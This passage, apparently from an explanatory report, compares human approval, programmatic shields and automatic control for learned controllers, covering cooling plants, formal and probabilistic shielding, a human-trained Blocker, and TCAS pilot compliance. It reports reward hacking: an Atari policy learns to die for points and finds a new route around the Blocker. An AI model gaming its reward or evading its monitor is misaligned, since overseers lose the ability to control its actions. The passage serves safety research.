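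The trial took place at a university cooling plant and at a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and the rule-based controller ran on alternate days. The researchers discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The AI used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex, and kept within the limits about as often as the rule-based controller.

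This is a better comparison than either data-centre claim, and the baseline was fairly demanding because engineers had tuned the rule-based controller. However, both tests ran between the warm and cool seasons. The AI saved less in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was near its maximum capacity and there was less to optimise, so savings over a full year could be lower.

Getting the system to work took a lot of engineering. The historical data came from a controller that nearly always made the same choices, so the neural networks learned to predict energy use without using the controller's actions. The team tested the networks against a few dozen relationships that engineers knew to hold, such as that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. They also chose the networks' inputs by hand and trained only on data from AI control, though the rule-based controller had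 produced about ten times as much data.

Specifying the constraints was also difficult, because facility managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of rules left the controller with no permissible action. Others forbade actions that the rule-based controller was taking, and the team worked with Trane to relax them.

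Sensors drifted out of calibration, and some decisions took effect on very different timescales from the rest. To stop chillers switching on and off more than once every two hours, the team used handwritten rules instead of the learned model to set the number of running chillers. They couldn't measure how much any of these fixes helped, because a fair comparison would have taken too long.

In one case, the limit for water in a shared pipe was 45°F, but a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the water in the pipe to 45°F. A person asked to approve that setting could easily have rejected a good action because 47 is above the limit of 45.

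### Deployments and measurements since 2025

The strongest recent savings figure is 14–21% of energy, from a policy trained on past logs and used in a production data centre. Zhan and colleagues reported it in 2025, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) restore human review as an option. They first test candidate actions on a digital twin, a simulation that they calibrate to a real data centre and update with its sensor readings. An expert can then review the predicted results and approve the action, change it, or switch to a more conservative policy. The best policy used 4.09% less energy than conventional rules while keeping temperature and humidity within their limits, but this result comes from the twin, not the physical plant. Zhang and colleagues don't measure whether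 expert review catches bad actions.

Zhang and colleagues propose this design partly because operators have become more wary of AI. They cite surveys by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory body, in which the share of respondents who trusted AI-based decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024. They attribute the fall largely to a growing awareness that AI can add new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to understand.

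There is little evidence from long-running deployments. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of their predictions to the energy actually saved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the work by Luo and colleagues as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Why direct control was acceptable

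Much of a cooling plant responds slowly enough for a monitor to detect a problem and correct it. A bad setpoint usually does limited harm in five minutes and, unlike a dose of insulin, can be reversed by the next action. These slow dynamics give a person time to think before approving an action, but they also make it safer to rely on correction afterwards.

The limits are also relatively easy to state. For example, the data centre that Zhang and colleagues simulate has to keep the air entering its equipment between 18 and 27°C. Clear limits can even make live experiments acceptable. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a separate Google system varied fans and water valves at random for three hours on a live server floor. It made a change every 30 seconds, within a safe range and with a cap on the size of each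 step. Still, experienced managers may know the limits without being able to write them all down, as the trouble that Luo and colleagues had with their constraints shows.

Energy use is a good objective because a meter can measure it, and owners can compare days with and without the policy. But it isn't a safe objective by itself. Luo and colleagues' reward is the negative of the energy used, so without constraints the best policy would turn the cooling off, much like the insulin controller that learns to give no insulin. The constraints have to protect everything else the owner and occupants care about.

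The fallback probably mattered most. Rule-based controllers already ran these plants, so returning to them loses some energy savings but keeps the building cool. In the cost condition, K, the harm done by the fallback, is therefore close to zero. c is also small, because a human approver who wrongly rejected a good action would waste only a little energy. The main burden of human approval would be r, the effort of reviewing 288 actions a day, and this review could prevent only the harm that the automatic checks had missed.

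Under direct control, the operators' job moved from approving actions to setting limits and noticing when something was wrong, which exposes them to errors of omission instead of commission. Luo and colleagues found some sensor faults only by watching the controller closely or investigating why it had switched off. Neither Google's posts nor Luo and colleagues' paper measures how reliably operators notice such problems.

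## Shielding: blocking unsafe actions by program

A formally derived shield comes with a proof that it will prevent violations of a safety rule, unlike Google's checks on cooling actions. Engineers write down the rule and a simple model of the environment, and an algorithm works out which actions could lead to a violation, even several steps later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to learned policies, using the valve of a hot-water tank as its worked example.

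### The tank and its rule

The tank holds 100 litres. Every second, a controller sets the inflow valve to open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed one lets in nothing. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out in either case. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. The policy has to learn which levels save energy, while keeping to a safety rule with four parts:

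- The level always stays above 0.
- The level always stays below 100.
- Once the valve closes, it stays closed for at least three seconds.
- Once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds.

The last two parts limit wear on the valve. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, where G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The third part becomes

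G( (open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close) )

Whenever the valve closes, it stays closed for at least three steps.

Shields of this kind can enforce only *safety specifications*, which are rules whose every violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be undone later. "The tank fills within ten minutes" is a safety specification, but "the tank eventually fills" is not, because the tank could always fill later.

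The model can leave out anything the rule doesn't mention, so this one ignores the heater. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, describe the same tank in whole litres, which makes the arithmetic easy. The inflow is 1 or 2 when the valve is open, the outflow is 0 or 1, and

new level = old level + inflow − outflow

Each second, the level therefore rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 litre if it is closed.

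### Solving the game

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game. The controller chooses the valve setting, the environment chooses the flows, and the controller wins if it never breaks the rule. A state of the game records the water level, the valve setting, and how many more seconds the valve has to keep that setting. A state is *winning* if the controller can keep to the rule forever from there, whatever the flows turn out to be. The algorithm finds the losing states first, by working backwards from violations:

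1. Mark every state with a level of 0 or 100 as losing.
2. Mark every state from which the environment can force a losing state within one second. If the valve has to stay open for at least one more second at 98 or 99 litres, the level can reach 100. If it has to stay closed for at least one more second at 1 litre, the level can reach 0.
3. Repeat with the larger set. If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds at 96 litres, the level can reach 98 with one second still to go, which step 2 marked as losing. The same goes for 97 litres, and for 2 litres with the valve closed for two more seconds.
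4. Stop when another round adds nothing, which in this case happens straight away.

This whole-litre version has only nine losing states besides the violations. The game that Alshiekh and colleagues build has 602 states, most of them winning.

The shield allows an action only if it leads to a winning state whatever the flows are. If W is the set of winning states, then in state g

allowed(g) = { a : for every possible flow, the next state is in W }

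If the controller opens the valve at 93 litres, the level can reach 95, 97 and then 99, at which point the valve can close again. Opening it at 94 litres could bring the level to 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. A program that checked only one second ahead would allow it even at 97, because the level could rise only to 99 in that second, but the tank could overflow in the next. Closing the valve at 4 litres can bring the level down to 3, 2 and then 1 before it can open again, but closing it at 3 could empty the tank.

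| Valve now (free to change) | Level in litres | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | Open |
| Closed | 2–93 | Open or stay closed |
| Closed | 94–99 | Stay closed |
| Open | 1–3 | Stay open |
| Open | 4–97 | Close or stay open |
| Open | 98–99 | Close |

If the valve changed less than three seconds ago, the only allowed action is to leave it alone. At most levels the shield allows both actions, so the policy can look for the setting that saves the most energy.

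### Before or after the policy chooses

A *preemptive* shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from. With the valve closed at 95 litres, the list contains only "stay closed". A *post-posed* shield lets the policy choose first and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. If the policy chooses to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed.

Post-posed shields work on policies that have already been trained, and the policy needs no information about the shield. When the shield blocks an unsafe action, it substitutes a fallback action. If there are more than two actions, the policy can rank several and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. The fallback is then often the policy's second choice, and it is available immediately.

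If a shield replaces an unsafe action while the policy is still training, the designer must decide what reward to assign to the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The first is a penalty, which teaches the policy to avoid the action but doesn't guarantee that it will. The second is to assign the same reward that the replacement action receives, which gives the policy no reason to avoid the unsafe one. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training under either option.

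Shielding did not slow learning in the experiments. Shielded policies for the tank found the best strategy much sooner than unshielded ones. In a simulation of a car driving round a block, the shielded policy never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and interferes minimally. Correctness means that no policy can break the rule while the shield is on, provided the model includes everything the environment can do. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far.

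The shield therefore has a 100% catch rate for actions that would break the written rule, and this rate doesn't fall as requests increase, as a tired reviewer's would. The false rejection rate can still be high if the model is too cautious. For example, if 1 litre per second always flowed out of the real tank, opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe, but the shield would block it.

The proof doesn't help if the model is too optimistic. If a surge in pressure brought in 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could take the level to 102. The algorithm counts any event that the model rules out as a win for the controller, so the guarantee doesn't cover such a surge. Wrong measurements have a similar effect. If the level sensor read 2 litres too low, the shield would allow the valve to open at a true level of 95. Faults of that size are realistic, since one of the chiller sensors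 in Luo and colleagues' trial was 2°F out.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this requirement is unavoidable, because without a model there is no way to know which actions are safe in which situation.

### Shields that accept some risk

Planning for the worst case can be stricter than necessary. In the simulation by Waga and colleagues, the two possible inflows are equally likely, and so are the two possible outflows. The level of an open tank therefore has a one in four chance of rising by 2 litres in any second. Opening the valve at 94 litres causes an overflow only if this happens three times in a row, which has a probability of 1/64, or 1.6%.

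A *probabilistic shield* calculates a risk like this for every action and blocks the action if the risk exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · P_min(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and P_min(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from s′. For the tank, the risk of opening the valve rises steeply with the level.

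| Level when the valve opens | Risk of overflow | Lowest of the thresholds 1%, 5% and 20% that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 0 | 1% |
| 94 | 1.6% | 5% |
| 95 | 10.9% | 20% |
| 96 | 34.4% | None |

A higher threshold gives the policy more freedom, which is useful if a fuller tank saves energy. But the threshold limits the risk of each decision separately, and these risks add up. A policy that opened the valve at 94 litres on 50 occasions would have about a 54% chance of at least one overflow, even though a 5% threshold would allow each of those decisions. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs to know how often the policy will come close to it.

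Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues tested probabilistic shields on a two-player version of the computer game Snake in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Each player steers a snake through corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. While the snake travels along a corridor, the shield estimates the probability of a collision for each direction the snake could take at the next crossing. The shield always took less than a second to look up to 17 steps ahead. An earlier shield for a comparable map, which calculated the risk of every situation in advance, took about six hours to look 10 steps ahead.

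A simple learned policy won 96 of 100 games with this shield, while one trained and run without it won 54. In a later experiment, however, a strict shield that blocked any turn with more than a 1% risk led to slightly lower rewards in training than one with a 50% threshold. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a slight danger of collision, which gave the other snake time to finish first.

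A limited lookahead also lets the snake enter a position where every turn is risky. The shield then allows only the safest turn, because blocking all of them would leave the snake with no move.

### A current toolkit

Pranger and Könighofer observe that the theory of shielding is well developed but that researchers rarely use it in reinforcement learning, mainly because it takes expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering. Their toolkit has two parts. TempestPy, a software library, calculates the risk of every action in every state before training, then blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold while the policy trains or runs. MiniGridSafe provides small grid-worlds with hazards and generates a model of each one automatically.

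In one of these worlds, an agent must cross slippery tiles next to lava to reach a goal. Each slippery tile has a 10% chance of pushing it north or south. Pranger and Könighofer trained policies with shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and without a shield. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

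In the other world, the agent has to avoid an opponent that patrols a fixed route. The shield allows no risk and assumes the opponent will always make the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, whereas the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

These worlds suit shielding because the program that creates each one also generates its model, so the two always match. Elsewhere, users have to build the model themselves and write a function that maps each sensor reading to a state in it. The toolkit also lists every state individually, which limits it to small problems.

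### Why the shield has to stay on

Könighofer and colleagues tested whether a policy trained under a shield learns to act safely without it. They paused training at regular intervals and had each policy play 1,000 games without a shield. In most of their experiments, the policies trained under a shield collided more often than those trained without one.

After training, they compared policies whose rewards encouraged risky attempts to cut off the other snake. The shield in the last column used a 1% threshold.

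| Shield during training | Wins in 1,000 games without a shield | Wins in 1,000 games with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| Blocks unsafe actions | 698 | 906 |
| Blocks and penalises them (1% threshold) | 776 | 919 |
| Blocks and penalises them (50% threshold) | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four policies did about equally well and never lost to a collision. Without it, the policy that had trained with no shield did best. It had crashed many times in training and been penalized each time. An ordinary shield prevents the crash and therefore the penalty, so the policy may not learn to prefer a safe turn to a dangerous one.

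Könighofer and colleagues tried to fix this by penalizing the policy 100 points for every action the shield blocked, but this helped only partly. They suggest that the penalty often falls on a turn that could lead to a collision several moves later, which makes it harder for the policy to learn what the danger is.

An operator who hopes to remove a shield once the policy has a good record needs to know how often the shield blocked the policy's actions. A year without violations is evidence about the shield, since the policy may have proposed unsafe actions every day. Even a low number of blocked actions would be weak evidence that the policy is safe on its own if the policy was still learning, as an earlier experiment with a human in place of the shield showed.

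### A person as the shield

People can often recognise a dangerous action but can't write a rule that describes it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train a program to recognise such actions. A person watches a policy as it learns, blocks any catastrophic action and substitutes a safe one, and the policy receives a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to imitate the person's decisions and takes over for the rest of training. The Blocker resembles the language-model classifiers that now screen the actions of some software agents.

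The researchers chose a catastrophe for each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Two of the researchers watched each game for about four hours, with play slowed down. A person could prevent any of these catastrophes at the last moment without being good at the game.

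The scheme prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the policies still learned to play well. Without supervision, the policy caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other policies, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because its score is a misspecified reward. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, which is worth more points than struggling through the second, so the policy learns to die at that moment. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the policy found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it, in a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. The death rate then rose almost to that of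 an unsupervised policy.

Saunders and colleagues then found mistakes in the human labels and spent 20 minutes correcting them. The retrained Blocker reduced deaths to 0.0001 per frame, from 0.002 before the correction and 0.005 with no supervision, but the aim had been to prevent every death.

They also tested penalties without blocking. Policies trained this way never completely stopped causing catastrophes, even when the penalty was larger than anything they could gain. In Pong, the policy tended to forget how bad the forbidden zone was after avoiding it for a while. The researchers confirmed this by measuring how often a policy with a Blocker still attempted a catastrophe, which was 0.012 times per game during learning and 0.003 after they switched learning off.

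The human labour was the biggest obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one frame, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of frames a person has to watch for each example. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little over four hours. Once the policy had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with a policy that good would have required about 110 days of watching, or roughly 22 hours for each catastrophe, assuming the person never got tired.

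Later work has reduced the person's role. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), human-supervised robot training still generally relies on an operator to watch, decide when to step in, and provide the correction. In the paper's design, a second learned agent that trains alongside the robot's policy decides when to step in, provides the correction, and decides when to hand control back. A person can still take over as a last resort.

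### Can a shield make up for a bad reward?

A shield can block the behaviour that a misspecified reward produces only if that behaviour breaks one of the shield's written rules and the shield has an accurate enough model to prevent the violation. Suppose the tank's reward penalises only the heater's energy use, and the heater uses the least energy when the tank is nearly empty. The policy would learn to keep the level at a few litres, and the building would run out of hot water whenever several people wanted some. The shield would allow this because the level stays above 0. A rule setting a minimum level for the morning would solve the problem, but someone would have to anticipate the need for it.

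The shield's overall catch rate is therefore roughly the share of bad actions that its rules cover. That share doesn't have to be high for the shield to be worth having. In the invented case used earlier, if the shield blocks 1% of the good actions, has a harmless fallback and costs almost nothing to run, it breaks even at a catch rate of about 2.5%, compared with 34.5% for the human reviewer. A shield whose rules cover 30% of the bad actions is therefore worth adding, but it shouldn't be relied on alone, because it reduces the expected harm only from 2 units per decision to 1.4.

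Training can also reduce the shield's coverage. A policy with a misspecified reward can earn more by finding harmful behaviour that the shield allows, as the Road Runner policy did when it moved to the corner of the screen. Rules that cover most of the harmful actions a policy takes early in training may therefore cover far fewer of those it takes later. A formally derived shield with a correct model doesn't have the Blocker's gaps, because it blocks every violation of its rule whatever the policy learns. However, the policy can still learn any harmful behaviour that the rule permits.

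### Shields that learn

One answer to the part of the objection about the model is to make the model more cautious. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit can replace uncertain probabilities with an opponent that always chooses the worst outcome. The shield then no longer depends on those probabilities being right, but it blocks more safe actions and still can't account for events that the model leaves out.

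Waga and colleagues instead have the program learn the model from experience. As the policy trains, the program records the policy's actions and their results, groups histories that seem to lead to the same results, and regularly rebuilds the shield from the resulting model. The shield allows any action it has no data on, because otherwise the policy could not explore. In a car-racing simulation, this reduced the number of training runs with undesired behaviour by about 77%. In a small grid-world with another moving robot, the number fell only from about 7,000 to 5,600, and the finished policies were safe in 73% of test runs, compared with 80% for those trained without a shield.

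The guarantee is also weaker, because it holds only once the policy has explored enough for the learned model to be accurate. By then the policy has already caused some of the accidents that the shield should prevent. Someone still has to specify which events are undesired, so learning the model doesn't supply missing rules.

In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022) instead let the list of forbidden actions grow. Whenever an agent makes a catastrophic mistake, their program stores the situation and the action in a table, and the shield blocks that combination from then on. Agents can share the table, so one car's mistake would keep the rest of its fleet from repeating it. In a grid-world with hidden lava, ten agents with a shared table learned the best route about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables. Several other methods for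 safe learning mostly taught the agent to stand still.

This method can handle some misspecified rewards, because the judgement that an action was catastrophic doesn't have to come from the reward. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that experts could identify the fatal action afterwards, as investigators do with aviation accidents. The method needs each catastrophe to happen once, so it is little help if the first one is unacceptable. It also assumes that exactly the same situation can recur and that there are few enough mistakes to store. A neural network could extend the table to similar situations, but it might then block safe actions or allow a known mistake.

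The table also works only when harm can be traced to a particular action. In the glucose simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, one policy did harm by tending to give slightly too little insulin, so an investigator would find no single dose to add to the table.

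## Aircraft collision avoidance: advice to pilots and automatic manoeuvres

Airliners carry a system that detects a likely collision and instructs the pilots to climb, descend or level off, usually less than a minute before the two aircraft would meet. In most aircraft the instruction has no effect unless the pilots act on it within seconds, though some newer aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically. Radar recordings show how crews responded to more than a thousand of these instructions. They are rare evidence from outside a laboratory of how a system works when it relies on people to carry out its instructions.

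### How TCAS chooses an instruction

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which report their altitude by radio, and estimates the time until the closest approach, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. For example, two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 30 seconds left.

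TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the time to closest approach drops below a lower threshold (15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude) and the predicted vertical gap is too small, it issues a *resolution advisory* (RA). An RA is a vertical speed instruction, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or to level off. TCAS projects both a climb and a descent and chooses the one that gives more separation, favouring manoeuvres that don't cross the other aircraft's altitude. If both aircraft receive RAs, their units coordinate by radio so that one RA is upward and the other downward. TCAS reassesses the RA every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse it.

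The timing of a resolution advisory (RA) depends on an assumption about how the pilot will respond. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, describe the assumed response as a 5-second delay followed by an acceleration of 0.25 g. An aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the RA comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, a pilot who responds as assumed changes altitude by about 460 feet in that time. Each additional second of delay reduces this by 25 feet.

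### How ACAS X computes its policy

Engineers wrote TCAS's rules and thresholds by hand. For its successor, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote a probabilistic model of encounters and a list of penalties for undesirable outcomes, and had a computer work out the best policy. Radar data helped them build the model, but the computer optimised the policy against that model rather than learning it by trial and error, so neither ACAS X nor TCAS is a learned policy in the strict sense. With either system, the pilot still has to decide whether to act on a machine's recommendation.

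The method is *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end of the encounter. The state consists of the vertical gap between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the time left until they are closest horizontally, and the instruction currently in force. A near collision has a very high cost, and alerts and reversals have small ones. If V_t(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with t seconds left, then

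V_t(s) = min over a of [ cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t−1}(s′) ]

Here a is the choice of instruction (or of silence), and the sum runs over the states s′ that could follow a second later. At t = 0 only a near collision has a cost. The computer uses the values at t = 0 to find the best choice at t = 1, then repeats this for t = 2 and so on. It stores the results in a table that the aircraft looks up in flight. The method for computing the water tank's shield also worked backwards, but the shield had to be safe whatever the environment did, whereas ACAS X minimises the average cost.

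The pilot's response is part of the probabilities P. For example, if the pilot in the model has a one in six chance of starting the manoeuvre each second, the average delay is 5 seconds. This assumption affects the best time to alert the pilot.

Suppose two aircraft are on course to collide in 25 seconds, but there is a 90% chance that one of them will level off within 10 seconds, as its crew already intends. The penalty is 0.01 for an alert and 1 for a collision. The system can alert now, or wait 10 seconds and alert only if the danger remains. These numbers are invented.

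| Who responds | Early alert fails | Late alert fails | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot | 2% | 10% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| Slow pilot | 4% | 20% | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Autopilot | 1% | 3% | 0.011 | 0.004 |

Waiting is slightly better than alerting at once with a typical pilot, and much better with an autopilot. With a slow pilot, the system should alert at once, although nine out of ten such alerts would be unnecessary. So a system that relies on a pilot has to alert earlier and more often than one that manoeuvres the aircraft itself, even when the pilot complies.

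### What European pilots did

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, used radar recordings to check whether crews follow resolution advisories (RAs). In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) cover 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. They counted 1,503 RAs, about one per 6,000 flight hours, so habituation from constant alerts is unlikely to explain their findings.

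They looked at the first RA in each encounter, provided it lasted at least 8 seconds, and scored the response in two ways. Their original method follows industry guidance and checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. An alternative method, added after experts commented on the first edition, allows for the aircraft's initial speed, a 5-second reaction time and the expected acceleration.

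| Response | Original, at 8 s | Original, at 12 s | Alternative, at 8 s | Alternative, at 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 17% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

Under the original method, the improvement at the 12-second check probably comes mostly from the extra time, as Michalski and Drozdowski suggest. But that check also leaves out RAs that had already ended, so it covers a somewhat different set of encounters.

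The two methods differ most in how many pilots they count as flying the wrong way. About 90% of the "opposite" responses under the original method were to instructions to level off. Aircraft that received one while climbing were typically climbing at more than 2,100 feet per minute. At 0.25 g it takes over 4 seconds to stop such a climb, so a pilot who starts after the permitted 5 seconds is still climbing at 8 seconds. The original method can count this correct response as opposite. The alternative counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction, and it finds hardly any. Michalski and Drozdowski say that recordings from the aircraft would be needed to settle which method is better, but they suspect that the original one overcounts. The scoring probably accounts for most of the reported third of pilots who manoeuvred the wrong way, a figure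 that IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* repeats on behalf of controllers' and pilots' associations.

### Why the published figures differ

Some summaries of the study give other numbers. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reports 1,184 advisories, with 33% flown in the opposite direction. *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2021) gives one RA per 6,567 flight hours. Both describe the study's first edition, from October 2020. The researchers later removed duplicate encounters and corrected some calculations.

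The current edition has 1,176 first resolution advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. The researchers couldn't score 144 of these because the radar messages didn't include the vertical speed limit pilots had to observe. Pilots followed the instruction in 391 (38%) of the remaining 1,032.

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* gives a much higher rate of correct responses from the same study, 58.7%. That is close to the 59% that the alternative method gives for airline pilots alone, so Airbus probably left out business, cargo and military flights. Business jet pilots had the lowest rate by that method, at 40%.

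By any of these figures, pilots often failed to follow instructions fully. The results for climb and descend RAs are the most worrying, because at best about a third of pilots followed them properly. Slow reactions don't explain all of this. Of the 35 crews who hadn't responded to a climb instruction at 8 seconds, at 12 seconds 20 still hadn't responded, 2 were going the wrong way and 13 no longer needed to respond. Pilots did no better with strengthened and reversed RAs, which mean that the original manoeuvre isn't working, and responded incorrectly to over half of them.

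### Why crews might not comply

Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots fail to follow resolution advisories (RAs), but they cast doubt on one popular explanation, that pilots ignore RAs at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft. Compliance with climb instructions was also poor above 29,000 feet, where pilots are less likely to see the traffic in time.

Many RAs also seem unnecessary to the crew. About 65% of the first RAs in the study were instructions to level off, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. The crew intends to level off anyway, but TCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its current vertical speed alone. In the United States, according to earlier work that Londner and Moss cite, 51% of RAs occur when the aircraft are safely separated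 by 500 feet of altitude. Crews who ignore an RA therefore usually come to no harm, and may learn that ignoring one is safe.

This makes compliance alone a poor measure of safety. Still, obeying an unnecessary RA usually means only a small detour, whereas ignoring a necessary one can lead to a collision. In the few very close encounters where a pilot was told to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 407 feet apart vertically if the pilot followed the instruction (4 cases), 295 feet if the response was too weak (12 cases) and 60 feet if the pilot went the wrong way (2 cases). The samples are tiny, but the pattern for climb instructions was similar.

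Non-compliance is also not random. Londner and Moss analysed 80,955 encounters in US radar data, counting a pilot as having responded if the aircraft reached just 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. In their model, the chance of a response depends on five things:

- whether the RA reverses the aircraft's current vertical direction;
- whether the aircraft are approaching parallel runways;
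- whether the instruction is to climb or descend;
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft;
- the aircraft's vertical speed.

Safety simulations usually give pilots the same chance of responding in every encounter. Londner and Moss found that this can underestimate the risk of collision, because pilots are less likely to respond in some dangerous encounters, which an average compliance rate can obscure.

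### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on course to collide near Überlingen. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller, who couldn't see these instructions, repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew obeyed him and kept descending, while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and also descended. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

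The Tupolev's pilots had conflicting instructions from two sources they had reason to trust, and little time to choose. The controller's instruction to descend was not dangerous by itself. The aircraft collided a little below 35,000 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed at its original altitude, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,000 feet beneath it. The descent was fatal because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. Coordinated advice is therefore harder to override safely than a recommended drug dose or cooling setpoint, because its value depends on what someone else is doing at the same moment.

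A clear order of precedence removes this dilemma. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) reports that the UN's aviation agency (ICAO) and national authorities decided that TCAS instructions take precedence over controllers' instructions, after crews had reacted inconsistently to alerts. IFATCA asks controllers to stop issuing instructions once a pilot reports an RA. It also asks pilots who decline an RA never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction, which led to the collision at Überlingen.

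### Letting the autopilot respond

Traditionally, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the RA by hand, as IATA, the airlines' trade association, has recommended. Airbus developed a mode in which the autopilot can stay on. A traffic advisory arms the mode and an RA engages it. The autopilot then steers to a vertical speed just inside the range that TCAS requires, and after the conflict it heads back towards the previously selected altitude at 1,000 feet per minute. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can take over at any time.

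If the pilots do nothing after an RA, an aircraft with ordinary TCAS continues on its current path, which risks a collision if the RA is necessary. In the automatic mode, the aircraft carries out the RA unless the crew intervenes.

Crews seem to accept automatic manoeuvres. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights and found that crews left the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories (RAs). This figure comes from the manufacturer and measures acceptance, not collisions prevented. When Airbus published it, only slightly more than 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had the automatic mode active, although many others had the equipment it requires.

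The main advantage of the automatic manoeuvre is that it reliably starts, though it isn't necessarily faster than an alert pilot. *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* describes it as starting within 3 to 5 seconds, with an acceleration of 0.15 to 0.25 g. A validation exercise by SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, found significant safety benefits when automatic responses began within 4 seconds, whatever pilot compliance rate the researchers assumed. Quicker responses also allowed RAs to be issued later, which should make them more acceptable to pilots and controllers. The autopilot row in the invented example above shows the same effect.

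Airbus also tries to prevent unnecessary RAs. If a traffic advisory occurs when the aircraft has nearly reached its assigned altitude, another function automatically slows the climb or descent, so TCAS no longer predicts a collision. The crew then has fewer RAs to respond to, and a larger share of them should be necessary.

### Manoeuvres that look wrong

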